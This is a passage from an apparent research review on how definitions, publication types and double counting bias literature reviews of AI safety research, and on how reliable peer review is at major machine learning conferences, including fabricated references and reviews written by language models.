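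ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. The definition includes research on robustness, explainability, bias, alignment and the testing of deployed systems. It usually excludes research agendas, purely theoretical work on ethics and most research on privacy, and policy research is less likely to qualify.

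To apply the definition, CSET staff labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept those whose flags were correct at least 74% of the time. ETO used these rules to label a larger set of articles and trained the final classifier on that set. Some false positives remain, and ETO describes the results as estimates.

Dividing the tracker's count by ETO's does not give the share of safety research that reaches a leading conference. The tracker has 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023, about 0.5% of ETO's 45,000, but ETO counts many papers on bias and explainability that the tracker puts in other classes. ETO's total also does not separate conference papers from journal articles and preprints.

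The second attempt is a bibliographic database of safety research on transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Its compilers asked safety organisations for their publications and searched the reference lists of earlier reviews. They aimed to include nearly all the formal works that these organisations produced from 2016 to 2020, and the database has about 360 of these. They were less systematic in selecting the other 570 or so items, which include older papers, blog posts and work from elsewhere.

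Here a publication can be a journal article, conference paper, preprint, thesis, book or institutional report. Blog posts count only if they are well known among safety researchers. A work counts as safety research only if it is motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI go well. The compilers excluded papers that researchers would probably have written anyway.

Researchers' motivation is hard to judge from outside. One machine learning researcher objected that the database listed DeepMind's papers on robustness but not very similar ones by university groups. The compilers agreed that this was inconsistent and said they would rather remove the DeepMind papers than add the others. Either choice affects the mix of publication types, because robustness researchers often publish at the large conferences.

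The number of technical safety papers in the database fell from 92 in 2019 to 82 in 2020, but the total including blog posts rose from 125 to 161. The compilers warned that they had collected posts haphazardly, that a post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper, and that they were probably missing some papers from 2020. Even so, someone who counted only the formal papers could have concluded that the field was shrinking.

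### Do narrower definitions bring in more preprints?

The peer-reviewed share probably depends on how AI safety is defined. Broad definitions include robustness, fairness and explainability, which researchers in many disciplines study and publish in established journals. Narrow definitions focus on risks from very capable AI, and much of the early work on these came from small organisations and online communities that had less need for journal credit. In *an alignment journal features and policies*, the founders of a journal for alignment research describe online distribution as "extremely rapid" but its feedback as very uneven. Literature reviews that search only indexed publications find less of this work, a limitation that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) acknowledge for their own mainly peer-reviewed sample in *AI Safety for Everyone*.

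The two Scopus studies fit the first half of this pattern. Journal articles make up 39.9% of the broad collection and 31.3% of the one limited to two phrases. The collections cover different years, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because the AI Index shows conferences losing share in AI research generally. The comparison can't test the second half of the pattern because neither study has a preprint category.

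As expected for a narrow subject, safety cases have many preprints. Their preprint share is 31.3%, compared with 23.7% for AI publications in the AI Index, although the search methods differ too much for the gap to mean much. Journal articles are also more common in this collection than in the two-phrase search. This is probably partly because the subject grew out of safety engineering, which has a strong journal tradition, and partly because conference papers were replaced with their journal versions.

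Research on a broad topic can also consist largely of preprints. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) covered a wide range of harms from the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Preprints were prevalent among the papers found in its search, which ran from January 2018 to July 2023. Most research on these models was very new, so many papers had had little time to get through review.

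The tracker's nearly empty categories are ambiguous for the same reason. It includes nine papers on control and five on model organisms. Researchers in those areas may mostly publish elsewhere, or the topics may be so new that their papers have yet to reach a conference. Counting preprints and posts on the same topics would help to distinguish these explanations, and the tracker's makers list that as possible future work.

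The figures therefore give some evidence that broad definitions bring in more journal articles, but only weak evidence that narrow ones bring in more preprints. A topic's age and original discipline seem to matter at least as much as how narrowly someone defines it.

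## How does the choice of publication types change what a review finds?

Leaving out some publication types distorts a review only if the omitted papers differ from the rest. The size of the error depends on how many papers are missing and how different they are.

### The size of the error

Suppose a reviewer wants to know what share of AI safety papers deal with a certain topic. Let W be the fraction of the literature that the review covers, p the topic's share among the covered papers, and q its share among the papers left out. The true share is then

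true share = Wp + (1 − W)q

The reviewer sees only the covered papers and reports p, so the error is

p − Wp − (1 − W)q = (1 − W)(p − q)

A negative error means that the review understates the topic.

In a hypothetical case, a review covers 40% of the literature, and a topic makes up 2% of the papers it covers and 10% of the rest. The topic's true share is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%. The review would report 2%, which is 4.8 percentage points too low and less than a third of the true share.

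If the topic were equally common in both groups, the review would have no error despite missing 60% of the papers. A review with high coverage can still be inaccurate, especially for rare topics. If a review covers 95% of papers, and a topic makes up 0.1% of those papers and 10% of the rest, the topic's true share is about 0.6%, six times what the review reports.

Figures in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) can be used to calculate how much leaving out some papers changes a result, although they divide papers by the authors' employers and not by publication type. Between January 2020 and March 2025, academic institutions produced the equivalent of 3,140 papers on generative AI, of which 438 (13.9%) were about safety and reliability. AI companies produced 1,272, of which 255 (20.0%) were about safety and reliability. The combined share is 15.7%, so a review of only the academic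 papers would underestimate it by 1.8 percentage points. The error is modest because academic papers make up 71% of the total and the two shares are fairly close.

The formula also works for averages, such as the average age of the AI models that researchers test. It is hard to apply because reviewers rarely know q, and researchers don't agree on the definition of the literature that W depends on. For most published reviews, a reader can judge the direction of the error but not its size.

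### Four reviews and what they left out

| Review | Covered | Left out | Main finding | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers, found by November 2023 | Forum posts, most preprints and company reports | Safety research addresses many practical problems with current systems | Understates work on existential risk |
| Roytburg and Miller | Proceedings of 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Preprints, journals, company reports | 83.1% of collaborations stay within the safety or the ethics community | Direction unclear |
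| Silva | Main-track papers from ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Workshops, journals, preprints, company reports | None of 2,182 safety papers names Black communities; 28 cover control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biorisk | Understates those four topics; unclear for race |
| *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* | 167 journal articles, conference papers and preprints, up to October 2023 | Company reports, forum posts, books, commentaries | Bias is the most common concern; two papers cover extreme or catastrophic risks | Understates catastrophic risks |

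The reviews differed in their reasons for choosing publication types. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted the standard of quality that peer review provides. Silva chose conferences that publish most of the peer-reviewed technical work on safety. The 2024 mapping looked for academic articles but also included preprints as a sign of which concerns people were raising, with a warning to treat the preprints' findings with caution.

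Roytburg and Miller excluded arXiv to avoid double counting and for two other reasons. Preprints have not passed peer review, so they may not represent participation in the two communities. Finding every relevant preprint would also have required following links between authors, which would have distorted a study of those links.

Three of the four reviews conclude that little of the research addresses catastrophic or existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or future. All three probably understate the share because they left out forum discussions of these risks and company reports describing tests for dangerous capabilities. Silva also left out the conferences' datasets-and-benchmarks tracks, where researchers might well publish such tests.

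Leaving out some publication types affects some conclusions more than others. The papers Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed show that safety researchers work on a wide range of practical problems, and including the omitted forum posts would not change that. But they also use the papers to challenge the view that AI safety is primarily about existential risk. This is a claim about proportions, so it depends on what they left out. They followed citations from 11 well-known works to find influential preprints, but this added only 117 candidates to the 2,666 from their database search, too few to change the balance much.

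Silva draws a more limited conclusion, that catastrophic risks are almost absent from the field's peer-reviewed output, and company reports can't contradict that. But the four topics in the table make up 1.3% of Silva's safety papers and 4.3% of those in the conference tracker from the previous section. Both counts include only conference papers, so the difference must come from the years, venues and classification methods.

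It is harder to tell how the choice of publication types affected the finding on race, because journals and company reports might mention Black communities more often or just as rarely. Silva's decision to read only titles and abstracts may matter more, because it would miss papers that name a community only in the main text.

The 2024 mapping shows that including preprints is not enough to remove the error. Its database search returned many preprints, yet only two of the 167 papers dealt with extreme or catastrophic risks. The search terms are one likely reason. They combined phrases such as "large language model" and "foundation model" with "risk", "harm" or "ethic", so the search would have missed a paper about "superintelligence" that used none of the model phrases. The researchers also followed citations from eight papers they had chosen on algorithmic harms.

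Search terms probably affected Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's results too. Their query accepted papers on machine learning that contained a form of the word "robust", and their largest risk category was noise and outliers in data. The formula applies to papers missing for any reason, so a reader can't attribute the whole error to publication types.

Including more publication types could move Roytburg and Miller's result in either direction. Preprints by safety organisations might reveal more collaboration within the safety community and raise the 83.1%, while policy reports with authors from both communities might lower it. They also found that only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author could be connected in five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5% expected by chance. More papers by the same authors could only add connections, so 16.9% is a minimum for those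 authors. But the figure expected by chance would also rise, so the gap might not close.

### Peer-reviewed evidence describes older models

Publication types also differ in how current their evidence is. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) collected 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 that tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and calculated how old the newest model tested in each was on the day of publication. The median age was 218 days for preprints, 504.5 for journal articles and 509 for conference papers. Someone who read only the journal articles would typically learn about models more than nine months older than those in the preprints.

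Journal review explains only part of the difference in model age between journal papers and preprints. Among papers with a known submission date, the newest model had a median age of 299 days when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. After adjusting for the year and how each paper was found, Gabashvili estimated that models in new preprints were 109 days younger than those in manuscripts just arriving at journals. Some of those manuscripts may already have been rejected elsewhere. The preprints and journal manuscripts were also different papers, many of them medical, so authors who post preprints may simply work faster or choose newer models.

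In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) found a larger gap in a hand-picked set of 40 publications, where the median age was 395 days for 25 journal articles and 56 days for 14 preprints. Including preprints makes recent evidence more likely but does not guarantee it. In three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models tested had been released 455 to 722 days earlier.

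In medicine, the average time between a model's release and a study of it rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in mid-2026, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). Some increase was inevitable, because hardly any chatbots were old in early 2023. Researchers did switch to newer models, but too slowly to stop the delay from growing. If they had kept testing the same mix of model families as in 2023, the delay would have reached nearly 33 months.

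Researchers also often test models that are behind the best available at the time. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, compared the models in 12,668 papers with the most capable public model on the estimated date of each test. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers that stated their test dates, the median gap was 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates inflate the larger figure, or researchers who report dates tend to use better models.

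Only 18.4% of the full texts examined gave a test date, and an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A reviewer who relies on abstracts can therefore easily mistake a result about an old model for one about current systems.

Publication delays usually lead reviews of AI capabilities to underestimate what current models can do. A safety review might understate the risk by missing a dangerous skill that only newer models have, or overstate it by describing a weakness that developers have since fixed.

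### Counting one study twice

Adding preprints creates a different problem if the reviewer doesn't match them with their published versions, because some studies are then counted twice. In an invented literature of 100 studies, 50 exist only as preprints, and 10 of these are on the topic of interest. The other 50 have both a preprint and a conference version, and 5 of them are on the topic. The true share is 15%, but a reviewer who counts every version would find 20 of 150 papers on the topic, or about 13%.

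A reviewer who reads only the conference papers finds that five of the 50, or 10%, are on the topic. A reviewer who adds all the preprints without matching them to the conference papers has 150 records, of which 20, or 13.3%, are on the topic. The wider search removes only two-thirds of the error because it counts each published study twice.

Duplicates are common. For *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) searched two bibliographic databases and three preprint repositories for experiments comparing the persuasiveness of language models and people. Of the 199 records they found, 87 were duplicates. Presumably some were the same version in two databases, and others were a preprint and its published article.

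Double counting does more damage in a meta-analysis, which combines numerical results from several studies into one estimate. A study that appears twice gets too much weight, and the margin of error comes out too small because the two appearances are treated as independent evidence. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming experiments, handles a related problem with a statistical model that groups results from the same study. That method works for two versions of a paper only if the reviewer has noticed that they report the same experiment.

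Excluding preprints prevents double counting, but it also removes every study that exists only as a preprint. Matching preprints to their published versions takes more work but avoids both problems.

Counting every version can still be right for some questions. Gabashvili did so on purpose, because the study was about when findings become available, and a preprint and its journal article come out on different dates.

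### Results that nobody publishes

Searching more publication types does not eliminate publication bias. Some evidence of this bias comes from a narrow part of machine learning. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that McGreivy and Hakim examined 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations that describe fluids. In 93% of them, the researchers claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on comparisons with a weak traditional method.

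The 93% alone would be weak evidence of publication bias, since researchers often improve a method until it works and only then write a paper. The weak baselines are stronger evidence because many of the reported successes might have been null results in a fair comparison. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that negative results were missing because researchers almost never publish them. Their figures cover one subject, so they don't show how common the problem is in AI safety.

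Scheel and colleagues, whose work the same 2026 paper describes, made a more direct comparison in psychology. They found positive results in 96% of 152 standard papers and in 44% of 71 registered reports, which journals commit to publishing regardless of their results. Psychologists may choose registered reports for ideas they are less sure of, which would explain part of this very large difference.

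*Position* (2024), a paper urging machine learning researchers to embrace negative results, links publication bias to gatekeeping and incentives to produce positive findings. It names one NeurIPS workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", that showcases unexpected negative results. A review that excludes workshops will miss these papers, so its choice of publication types adds to the existing publication bias.

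Statistical methods can give some warning of missing studies. A funnel plot graphs each study's measured effect against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely and evenly around the average, while large studies should be close to it. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, the plot becomes lopsided. Egger's test checks whether the plot is more lopsided than chance would explain. The trim-and-fill method estimates how many studies are missing and recalculates the average as if they were included.

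Hölbling and colleagues used both methods. Egger's test indicated a lopsided plot (p = 0.018), but trim-and-fill added no studies, and they concluded that the risk of publication bias was low. That conclusion is too confident because they had only 12 estimates, from seven studies, which is barely above the minimum of ten recommended for these tests. A plot can also be lopsided because small and large studies really differ, for instance in the models they tested.

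These methods need a comparable effect and a margin of error from every study, so they can't be used in a review that counts topics.

### How to detect and reduce the error

Four steps make the effect of publication types visible:

1. Record each paper's type on the date of the search, since a preprint may later become a conference paper.
2. Merge all versions of a study into one entry, but keep the details of each. The latest version usually has the most complete results, while the earliest shows when the findings became available.
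3. Report the main result separately for each publication type, with the number of papers behind it.
4. Carry out a sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation under different inclusion rules to see whether the conclusion changes.

A simple sensitivity analysis would compare the result from all papers with the result from peer-reviewed papers only, then leave out each publication type in turn. Meta-analysts do something similar when they remove one study at a time to check that the result doesn't depend on any single study. If the conclusion stays the same throughout, readers can use it without first deciding whether unreviewed work should be included. If it changes, they need to see all the results, not just the one the reviewer prefers.

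When preprints give a different answer from other papers, the reason may be that they are newer, cover other topics or come from other organisations. Reviewers can rule out some of these explanations by comparing papers from the same years that test the same models.

Reviewers can also estimate q by sampling the papers they left out. In the invented case at the start of this section, suppose the reviewer draws a random sample of 100 omitted papers and finds ten on the topic. The 95% confidence interval for q is about 5.5% to 17.4%. Putting those values into the formula gives a true share between about 4% and 11%. The estimate is imprecise, but 100 extra papers are enough to show that the original 2% was too low.

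Drawing the sample is hard because nobody has a complete list of company reports and forum posts. The reviewer can instead calculate how different the omitted papers would have to be to change the conclusion. Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biorisk make up 1.3% of Silva's safety papers. If, for illustration, Silva's safety papers were 40% of all safety research, the four topics would have to make up about 16% of the rest to reach 10% overall. That share seems plausible for company reports on new models but much less so for journal articles, so the answer would depend on how many of each the review omitted.

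## How reliable is peer review at the large AI conferences?

Peer review at NeurIPS is far from reliable, though clearly better than chance. In experiments in 2014 and 2021, the conference had two committees review about a tenth of its submissions. The committees reached opposite decisions on about a quarter of these papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The experiments measured only how often reviewers agree, which doesn't show how often they are right. Other evidence suggests that reviewers overlook many errors, and they have more papers to read every year.

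### The two NeurIPS experiments

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) look back at the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs of the 2014 conference. They picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers into two groups, so that each chosen paper was reviewed twice, separately. Both reviews ended in a decision for 166 papers.

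Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment as chairs of the 2021 conference. They gave each chosen paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split these people at random into two committees, one for each copy of the paper. The committees did not know that a second copy existed. Authors learned about it just before the first reviews arrived and had to answer each set of reviews separately. The conference accepted a paper if either committee did, unless the other had found a fatal flaw.

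| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Committees split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Split expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In 2014, 43 of the 87 acceptances were for papers that the other committee rejected, a rate of 49.4% (Beygelzimer and colleagues give 49.5%). The 2014 rates are imprecise because there were so few acceptances. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would have kept between 38% and 62% of the accepted papers. The 2021 experiment was five times larger and gave nearly the same result, although submissions had grown more than fivefold between the two experiments.

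### How much one decision tells a reader

Acceptance was not random in 2021, even though one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other had accepted. A paper accepted by one committee had a 49.4% chance of acceptance by the other, while a rejected paper had a 14.9% chance. If decisions had been random, both chances would have been about 22.7%, the average acceptance rate. Acceptance by one committee therefore more than doubled a paper's estimated chance with the other, and rejection cut it by a third.

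At these rates, a committee would accept 227 of 1,000 submissions. A second committee would keep 112 of them and replace the other 115 with papers that the first had rejected. It would thus reverse about half of the acceptances but only 15% of the 773 rejections. If a literature review covers only NeurIPS papers, another committee would have rejected about half of them and accepted an equal number that the review leaves out.

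The 2021 rates count as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, excludes these papers and finds that the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the rest. Excluding them also raises a rejected paper's estimated chance of acceptance on a second review from 14.9% to 18.0%.

Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. Area chairs had marked the decisions that could go either way, and counting those as agreements lowers the 2021 disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed chairs the other committee's reviews and asked them to comment on papers where the two committees had disagreed. The chair called the paper borderline in 48% of the answers, stood by the original decision in 45%, and preferred the other committee's decision in 7%.

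In some more serious splits, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. For 24 papers, one committee unanimously favored acceptance and the other unanimously favored rejection.

Reviewers agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. The two committees in 2021 chose 29 and 25 papers for a talk or a "spotlight", a distinction given to a small share of accepted papers. Only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected from random choice. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers the other chose as spotlights. A NeurIPS spotlight is therefore poor evidence that a paper is better than an ordinary accepted one. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that decisions would be more arbitrary if the conference were more selective.

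One flaw in the experiment could have exaggerated the disagreement. For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the committee that had given higher scores. But just two of those papers got into the conference, so they can account for very few of the 203 splits.

### Has review become less reliable since 2021?

No conference appears to have repeated the experiment since 2021. Huang (October 2026) names 2014 and 2021 as the only direct measurements, and tries to estimate the same quantity from the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Huang separates the part of each score that a paper's reviewers share from the part they don't, then simulates two committees. They disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years.

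Those estimates are probably a little low. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it predicted 21.9% disagreement, but the real committees' rate was 26.6%. The public scores were recorded after reviewers had discussed each paper, so the method counts some of the agreement produced by discussion as a sign of quality. It also leaves out differences in judgment between area chairs.

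*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports a gloomier result, based on the scores reviewers gave before any discussion. In their model, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 for ICLR 2023 to 0.19 for ICLR 2027, where 1 means identical judgments and 0 means unrelated ones. If these first scores alone decided acceptance, a second set of reviewers would accept 56% of the papers the first set accepted for 2023, but 47% for 2027. The risk of rejection for a paper in the top tenth would rise from 13% to 25%.

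At least up to 2025, reviewers were no more careless than before. They disagreed about individual papers roughly as much, but they gave fewer high scores, so more papers fell near the acceptance cutoff. Most of the loss of reliability in 2027 came from changes to the rules. ICLR cut its scale from six levels to four, and papers had about three reviews each instead of nearly four. In a simulation with three reviews per paper and four score levels, about a fifth of the papers tied exactly at the cutoff.

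These are simulations, and the 2027 scores date from early November 2026, before the conference made its decisions. Arbuzov and colleagues also promote their own redesign of peer review. Their analysis of final scores found no trend between 2018 and 2025, in line with Huang. So there is no good evidence that final decisions became less consistent up to 2025, but there is some reason to expect this for 2027.

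### Why reviewers disagree

Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 review scores from 2014 to estimate how much of the variation was a matter of opinion. They modelled each score as a sum:

score = paper's quality + reviewer's general strictness + reviewer's own opinion of the paper

Quality contributed 1.28 to the variance in review scores, reviewers' strictness 0.24, and individual opinion 1.27. "Quality" here means whatever the scores from a paper's reviewers have in common. Correcting for strictness leaves a variance of 2.55, half of which comes from individual opinion.

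Individual opinion may account for more than half of the variation in scores. Averaging three reviewers' scores cancels out some individual opinion, so under the model the two committees' average scores should have correlated at about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their model's prediction of 0.50, but that prediction is for two single reviewers, not two committees of three. Huang corrects for this averaging in the 2021 experiment and finds that the scores of two single reviewers would correlate at only 0.26 to 0.32, which would mean that individual opinion makes up around 70% of the variation.

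Some disagreement between reviewers is unavoidable because they judge a paper's significance as well as its correctness. ICLR's chairs, explaining their submission rules for 2027, call correctness mostly objective, though laborious to verify, and significance "entirely subjective". When co-authors ranked their joint submissions to NeurIPS 2021 by merit, even they disagreed about a third of the time.

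A paper's rejection is weak evidence that its result is false, because reviewers may have believed the result but found it uninteresting.

### Agreement is not correctness

Making reviewers agree more would not necessarily make them better judges. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept the papers with the most references. Their decisions would be perfectly consistent and have nothing to do with quality.

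Discussion among reviewers can have a milder version of this effect. Arbuzov and colleagues found that the correlation between two reviews of the same ICLR 2025 paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had talked. At NeurIPS 2021, the average scores of two committees reviewing the same papers correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards. If discussion had mainly helped reviewers recognise good papers, the two committees' scores should have moved closer together. They hardly did, so much of the agreement within a committee may come from reviewers adjusting to one another.

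*APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models can be significantly more consistent than the human committees at NeurIPS. But a model that misses a certain kind of mistake may miss it every time, and similar models may miss it too.

Cortes and Lawrence even see an advantage in disagreement between committees. If all committees made the same mistakes, an unusual kind of paper might be rejected everywhere, however often its authors resubmitted it.

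### Do review scores predict citations?

Cortes and Lawrence used citations seven years later as a measure of quality, since there is no definitive list of the papers NeurIPS should have accepted. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, out of 1,264, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

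The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. Accepted papers all have high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens a correlation even if the scores are informative over the full range. A correlation of 0.22 is also small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in the citation measure. The 584 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence couldn't find were probably cited less than the ones they found, which may have distorted the result.

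Still, the reviewers missed some influential work. The most-cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Of the rejected papers traced, 427 had appeared at other venues, some just as prestigious, and 177 were only on arXiv.

Reviewers' confidence was the best predictor of citations among accepted papers, with a correlation of 0.25. Their answers to a separate question about a paper's potential impact had a slightly weaker correlation of 0.16. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations.

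Citations don't measure whether a paper is correct. Researchers may cite a paper because it is well known, because it was first, or because they want to refute it, while a careful null result may get few citations. Cortes and Lawrence add that citation counts miss a paper's use in industry, public policy and education. Their result therefore shows that reviewers predict influence poorly, but it doesn't show how well they detect errors.

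### Errors in accepted papers

A direct test of peer review is to put a mistake into a paper and see whether reviewers notice. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such experiment at a major machine learning conference, where only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. The result depends heavily on how well the experimenters hid the flaws.

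*To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for errors in 2,500 published papers. The checker found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, most often in mathematics and formulas.

| Venue | Average mistakes per paper | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR (2018–2025) | 4.49 | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS (2021–2025) | 4.68 | 30.8% |
| TMLR (2022–2025) | 5.28 | 36.0% |

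Most of these mistakes are small, such as a wrong symbol in an equation. The figures are surprisingly high for TMLR, the journal whose reviewers concentrate on whether the evidence supports the claims. This doesn't prove that its reviewers are less careful, because papers differ in length and longer ones have more room for mistakes. At NeurIPS, mistakes became more common over time even when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper.

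An AI checker also makes mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not count false alarms, which matter just as much for judging *To Err Is Human* because they would make its average too high, while missed errors would make it too low.

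### Fabricated references

Several accepted papers have cited sources that language models invented. These citations are useful for judging peer review because anyone with a search engine can confirm that a source does not exist.

The best-known counts come from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, by Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, reports a scan of 300 papers under review, which found at least one fabricated reference in 50 of them (17%). Each of these papers already had three to five reviews, and two had an average score of 8 out of 10.

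The 17% figure is unlikely to apply to all submissions. That would be more than 3,000 of the roughly 20,000 papers, but Esau and colleagues expected to find only hundreds.

GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 fabricated references and gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, about 1% either way. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), an academic study, also reports 100 references in 53 papers, but it reuses GPTZero's data and so doesn't confirm the count.

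GPTZero has an interest in finding many false references. Its chief executive told Fortune (2026) that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions. Its staff verified each listed case by hand and published the list so that others could check it. But the company defines false references broadly, counting real papers cited with invented co-authors or a reworded title as well as papers that don't exist. One research team replied that the listed reference in its paper had been garbled, and supplied the real source.

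Researchers with no product to sell have found the same problem at three conferences on language processing. For *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one fabricated reference, and half of those were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences.

A false reference shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked the source up. It doesn't make the paper's results wrong, and the NeurIPS organisers suggested to Fortune that authors may have given a language model a partial description of a real source and asked it to format the reference. Reviewers have little time to look up sources, and a missing source is much easier to spot than an error in a proof or in the code behind an experiment.

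### More papers than reviewers can handle

Submissions have grown much faster than conferences can find experienced reviewers.

| Conference | Earlier | Latest | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 9,122 (2021) | 21,575 (2025) | 2.4 times |
| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) | 3.8 times |
| ICLR (papers with reviews) | 4,833 (2023) | 40,458 (2027) | 8.4 times |

AAAI, a broader AI conference, had 22,423 manuscripts under review for its 2026 meeting. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (2026) reports that NeurIPS staff compared the titles and abstracts of papers submitted to AAAI and NeurIPS and found 47 exact duplicates, despite the ban on submitting to both at once. It adds that the true number of violations across venues is probably much higher.

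For ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. The next year's conference had received 125,048 reviews by early November. Arbuzov and colleagues assume three hours per review, at which rate these first-round reviews would take 188 years of full-time work.

Many authors submit papers without reviewing any themselves, which adds to the load on other reviewers. ICLR's chairs report that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing team. The chairs desk-rejected a quarter of these, without a full review. The rest were accepted about half as often as papers with an author who reviewed.

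### Machine-written reviews

Some reviewers have language models write their reviews. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports an analysis that classed 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. Pangram Labs, which did the analysis, sells an AI-text detector, as does GPTZero.

The same kind of test labelled nearly all reviews from 2022, before chatbots were widespread, as human-written, so the detector rarely labels ordinary human writing as machine-written. It may still misclassify reviews that a person wrote and a model polished. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often labelled such reviews as machine-written. The 21% could therefore include reviews by people who formed their own opinion and used a model only to improve their English.

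ICLR was similarly cautious with the detectors' results. In 2026, it ran two detectors and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely machine-written. The area chairs then judged the quality of those reviews (ICLR, 2026). ICLR was stricter about fabricated references. It checked every submission with software, had at least three people look at each flagged paper, and rejected the confirmed cases.

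Some reviewers use language models even when it is forbidden. ICML 2026 barred some reviewers from using them and allowed others to use them to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the full ban admitted using one, and 36.5% of those with limited permission admitted at least one forbidden use. The real figures may be higher, since only 1,486 people answered and Pangram's detector classified only 52.2% of the reviews written under the full ban as human-written.

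### Have the remedies worked?

ICML assigned some papers and reviewers to these two policies at random, so Kim and colleagues could measure the policies' effect, which was very small. Reviewers accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher.

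The small gain in ratings may have little to do with better judgment. According to *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners* (2025), a study at NeurIPS 2022 found that people tend to think longer reviews are better. Many reviewers in the ICML trial also broke the two rules it compared, which would hide some of the models' effect. Equal acceptance rates don't mean that the same papers were accepted or that reviewers caught the same errors.

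The evidence on automated feedback is more encouraging. Kim and colleagues describe a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, in which some reviewers received comments from a language model on their drafts. Of these reviewers, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and judges who did not know which reviews had been revised found them more informative. More informative reviews help authors, but they don't necessarily lead to more accurate decisions.

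Hiding authors' names from reviewers reduces one known bias. In a 2017 experiment at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, reviewers who could see the names favoured papers from well-known authors and top institutions. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR already hide authors' names.

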